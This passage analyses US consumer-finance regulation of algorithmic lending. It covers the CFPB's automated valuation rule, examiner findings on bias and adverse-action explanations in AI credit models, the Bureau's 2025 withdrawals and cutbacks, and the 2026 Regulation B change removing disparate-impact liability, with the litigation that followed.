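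Home valuations were the one area where the Bureau helped write a binding rule specifically about algorithms. Mortgage companies often use automated valuation models, which estimate a home's price from data such as recent sales nearby. An estimate that is too low can cost a homeowner a loan. In July 2024, six agencies adopted a rule for companies that use these models when making certain mortgages on people's main homes or packaging them for investors, as the CFPB's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity* describes. The rule had an effective date of October 1, 2025, according to the FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). (The FHFA, or Federal Housing Finance Agency, was one of the six.)

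Companies must have policies and controls to ensure confidence in automated valuations, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest and test random samples. The National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* notes that Congress had asked for these in the Dodd-Frank Act and that the agencies added a standard on fair housing. Because this is a rule, a company can break it by lacking proper testing controls, even if nobody proves that a particular valuation was wrong. The Bureau demanded that lenders validate their explanation tools, but no comparable rule required it.

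### What examiners found in lenders' models

Examiners had already been pressing lenders to validate their models. The Bureau had hired data scientists and engineers to test models alongside its examiners and lawyers, and in January 2025 it published some of their findings in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). The report named no companies and used the plural "institutions" even where a finding might concern only one, so the number of lenders involved is unknown.

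Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants at credit card lenders fared worse than white applicants in approvals and pricing, and that certain scoring models contributed to the gap. They looked for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that would serve the lender about as well with smaller disparities. They used free, open-source tools to build alternative versions with the same type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a version that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

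Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The lender retrains it many times, instructing the software to narrow that gap as well as predict defaults. One version approves 59% and 47%, and predicts defaults almost as accurately. The lender would then find it hard to defend the original model as necessary under Regulation B, which recognized disparate impact at the time.

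The Bureau did not set a figure for how much accuracy a lender should give up, which is the difficult part. It told the card lenders to record the business need each model served, measure how alternatives affected that need and document why they chose the model they did. The Bureau's finding is plausible, since a complex model can often reach similar accuracy in several ways, but outsiders cannot check it because the Bureau did not publish the size of the disparities or the loss of accuracy in its own alternatives.

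Some of the auto lenders' models used more than a thousand variables, including many that lenders have not traditionally considered. With so many variables, it is hard to tell whether some combination is standing in for race or another protected characteristic. The lenders had no process for properly reviewing variables before adding them. They kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without checking by how much, even when it might also predict a protected characteristic. Examiners told them to review each variable first and to look for less discriminatory models.

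The Bureau introduced this by repeating that consumer law has no "advanced technology" exception. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) replied that, as far as its writers knew, nobody in the industry had suggested there was one. That is a fair criticism. The Bureau and the industry actually disagreed about how much testing the existing law required.

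Examiners found that auto lenders using AI models had not done enough to ensure that their refusal notices complied with the law, and had not validated that their method of selecting the reasons for refusal produced accurate results. The Bureau did not report that any particular applicant had received a wrong reason. It cited an endnote in its own 2022 circular as the source of the duty to validate, which would have been a weak basis for a court case but was enough to get lenders to act in an examination.

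Examiners directed the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders changed their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the Bureau published its findings. The Bureau mentioned no penalties but noted that its enforcement office could find further violations if it took up a case.

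## Withdrawn guidance, staff cuts and the new credit rule, 2025 and 2026

On May 12, 2025, four months after publishing its examiners' findings on AI lenders, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both AI circulars. Its acting director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). He wanted the Bureau to issue guidance only where it was necessary and made compliance easier. The Bureau was also cutting its enforcement back to what statutes required, so it had less need for interpretations. Finally, he doubted that anyone had a strong claim to have relied on nonbinding documents.

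Vought did not argue that the AI circulars misread the law, and he wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". He did criticize the 2023 opinion on customers' requests for account information, which was also withdrawn, for treating fees as a likely violation when the statute doesn't mention fees.

The list also included documents that could benefit lenders, such as a January 2025 policy on no-action letters. It did not include the chatbot report, because the report was research rather than guidance.

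### What the withdrawal changed

The notice left ECOA, Regulation B and its official interpretations unchanged (NCLC, 2025). A lender using a black-box model therefore owed rejected applicants the same specific, accurate reasons in June 2025 as it had in April.

The withdrawal gave lenders less reason to worry about the Bureau. Vought wrote that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents while it reviewed them. Examiners had cited an endnote in the 2022 circular when they told auto lenders to validate their explanation tools. Without that endnote, examiners would have to base the same demand on the requirement that lenders give accurate reasons, which is harder when they can't identify an applicant who received an inaccurate one.

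NCLC argued that the circulars' reasoning could still persuade a judge, since courts decide for themselves what a statute means. It noted that courts still occasionally cite a Federal Trade Commission commentary on credit reporting that the agency withdrew in 2011. The argument should work well for the parts of the circulars that quote Regulation B and less well for the endnote, which cited no legal text. A future director could also restore the circulars as quickly as Vought withdrew them.

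In July 2026, a trade column by a vendor's chief executive described a "Circular 2026-03" in which the Bureau supposedly restated the notice duty for AI. The column appears to be the only source for it, and such a circular would fit poorly with Vought's policy on guidance. Lenders shouldn't treat it as real unless an official text turns up.

### A smaller Bureau

On December 1, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of the Bureau's cutbacks. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the Bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dismissed or withdrew 57% of its enforcement cases, on the grounds that they did not match its new priorities. It has since started one enforcement case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past.

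The Bureau lost 679 employees, almost 40% of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures. In 2026 it proposed cutting 1,152 full-time positions, or 67% of its workforce, which would leave fewer than 600. That proposal is still in litigation. The Bureau has also closed its regional offices. A plan to make all staff work from headquarters is on hold until a new Senate-confirmed director reviews it.

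In July 2025, Congress lowered the cap on the Bureau's Federal Reserve funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

The closed examinations probably matter most for AI lending. In January 2025 examiners were still reviewing the auto lenders' work on their explanation tools, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone finished that review.

Vought justified doing less partly by pointing out that states and other federal agencies enforce many of the same laws. But GAO found that the Bureau had also stopped taking part in multistate examinations and withdrawn from joint enforcement with states. The Bureau plans to focus less on companies in states that have and use "ample authority", a term it has not defined. It did not answer GAO's questions about trends in its supervision.

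The Bureau is also making less of its information public. In June 2026 it deleted supervisory reports, and in August it decided to stop publishing complaint narratives, which are customers' own accounts of what went wrong. The chatbot report had relied on complaints like these. The Bureau must still by law collect complaints and share information about them with other agencies, as NCLC noted when the withdrawal first put the public database in doubt. Regulators should still be able to spot a bank whose chatbot loses disputes, but researchers and lawyers will find it harder.

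### Removing the effects test

The Bureau then changed binding law by amending Regulation B. It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21. The Bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

The most important change for AI lending was the end of disparate-impact liability, which Regulation B called the "effects test". Under the old official interpretation, a lender could use a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group only if the practice met a legitimate business need and no less harmful alternative could reasonably meet that need as well.

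Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply for loans. The lender's model doesn't use race, but it uses the average default rate at each applicant's college. It approves 700 of the white applicants and 450 of the Black applicants. The lender then builds a version without the college variable, which approves 690 white applicants and 560 Black applicants. Among approved borrowers, 4.0% default under the original model and 4.1% under the new one.

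Under the effects test, the lender would have had trouble defending the original model, because the second version predicts defaults almost as well and cuts the gap in approvals from 250 to 130.

Under the amended rule, that comparison no longer establishes a violation. A neutral factor is illegal only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or hurt people on that basis. An email from a manager who added the college variable to keep Black applicants out would be good evidence of that intent. If the lender's software kept the variable because it improved accuracy, there may be no such intent. Machine-learning models usually select variables this way, so a rule that requires intent will miss a lot of what they do.

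The Bureau amended the sections on discouraging applicants, using information, special credit programs and self-testing, but left the notice requirement in section 1002.9 unchanged. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* also lists adverse action notices among the unchanged parts. If the college's default rate was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender still has to tell the applicant, but Regulation B no longer requires the lender to justify a factor with unequal effects.

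Regulators will learn less about why lenders refuse credit to small businesses, though. In a separate rule on May 1, 2026, the Bureau dropped reasons for denial from the data it planned to collect on small-business lending, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

The April rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. Under the rule, directing encouraging advertisements at one group does not count as discouraging everyone else, which matters when algorithms choose who sees an advertisement. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programs meant to reach underserved borrowers.

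GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review of the rule from May, reports that the Bureau expected lower compliance costs but lacked the data to quantify them. The Bureau also could not estimate the cost to borrowers, but acknowledged that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

Outside mortgage lending, most lenders can't ask applicants their race, so those that test their models for racial disparities estimate it statistically. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that this was still allowed, but it declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Elsewhere in the rule, it argued that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which it considers constitutionally suspect. A cautious lender might reasonably conclude that it is now riskier to look for a fairer model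 than not to.

### The dispute over ECOA's wording

The Bureau bases its case for the change on the text of the statute. The Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact under laws that refer to the consequences of an action as well as the motive. Employment law, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics.

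When the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, it relied on committee reports from Congress. The Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB now argues that such reports can't supply what the statute leaves out.

Two nonprofits and two companies that test lenders' models for bias sued on May 27, 2026. They argue in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that "on the basis of" does refer to effects, because the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They also say that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded ECOA in 1976, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

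The history helps the plaintiffs, but the point about wording seems to me a weak reading of the statute. The phrase comes from the Court's opinion in *Griggs*, and the employment law in that case had its own language about effects.

 

A stronger precedent for the rule's opponents is another section of the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in home lending. That section doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau responds that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. ECOA has no comparable exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the Bureau concedes that the Court explained this part of its ruling only briefly, so a judge could read it either way.

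Lower courts have not settled the question. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, without analyzing the statute's text, and two more have assumed that it does. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. On June 12, 2026, the Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) supported the Bureau's position, advising the Federal Trade Commission that the law covers only intentional discrimination.

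The two sides also disagree about whether disparate-impact liability hinders innovation. The CFPB suggested that it could burden AI developers and hold back models that would expand access to credit. The plaintiffs cite a comment from the Innovation Council, a trade group whose members include Upstart, that described the liability as promoting a "pro-innovation framework". Upstart had spent years testing its model for disparities under its no-action letters, so its trade group's support is some evidence that lenders can operate under disparate-impact liability.

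The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so lenders are working under the new version. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, and predicts that the losing side will appeal. It says the Supreme Court may well agree with the Bureau.

The court may decide the case without ruling on what ECOA covers. Mayer Brown (2026) identified standing as a possible obstacle, since the nonprofits must show that the rule directly interfered with their core work. The two testing companies may find standing easier to show, because they say they have already lost business. The plaintiffs also argue that Vought had no lawful authority to lead the Bureau, and the court could strike down the rule on that ground alone.

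### Who can act instead

Applicants can still sue lenders over false or vague reasons for a refusal, but they rarely know the reasons are false because they see only the lender's letter. Private suits are therefore a poor substitute for supervision, in which an examiner can ask for the model and test it.

An applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but she would have to persuade a judge to reject the Bureau's reading. The lender could then argue that it had followed the Bureau's rule in good faith, which can protect it from liability even if a court later strikes the rule down. On August 4, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment for the defendants in one disparate-impact case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026). The Chamber had asked the court to hold that ECOA does not allow such claims, but its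 summary of the decision does not mention a ruling that broad.

Mortgage applicants have a better route through the Fair Housing Act, though it doesn't help people refused a credit card or a car loan. The housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that disparate-impact claims would survive because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interpreted the statute. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit revived a class action over Navy Federal's mortgage lending (ABA Banking Journal, *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices*, 2026).

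State law matters more for those applicants. Every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, according to NCLC, and some of these laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that the state's law may do so. The Bureau's reading of ECOA does not bind state courts interpreting state statutes.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI in lending, over allegations that included a failure to test its models for disparate impact. One of the disputed variables was the average default rate at an applicant's college. A state can therefore take on a technical underwriting dispute without the Bureau's help, but a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and applicants in other states depend on their own attorney general having the staff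 and interest to act.

Colorado is trying a broader approach, with an amended AI law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is too early to know how the state will enforce the law, and Colorado will not have the Bureau's nationwide authority.

The Federal Reserve discussed AI credit denials again in remarks in November 2026. The remarks create no duties, but Fed examiners can still check denial notices at the mostly smaller banks they supervise for ECOA compliance. The Fed can't take over the Bureau's job, assigned by Congress, of examining the largest banks and many of the nonbank lenders that adopted machine learning early for compliance with consumer law.
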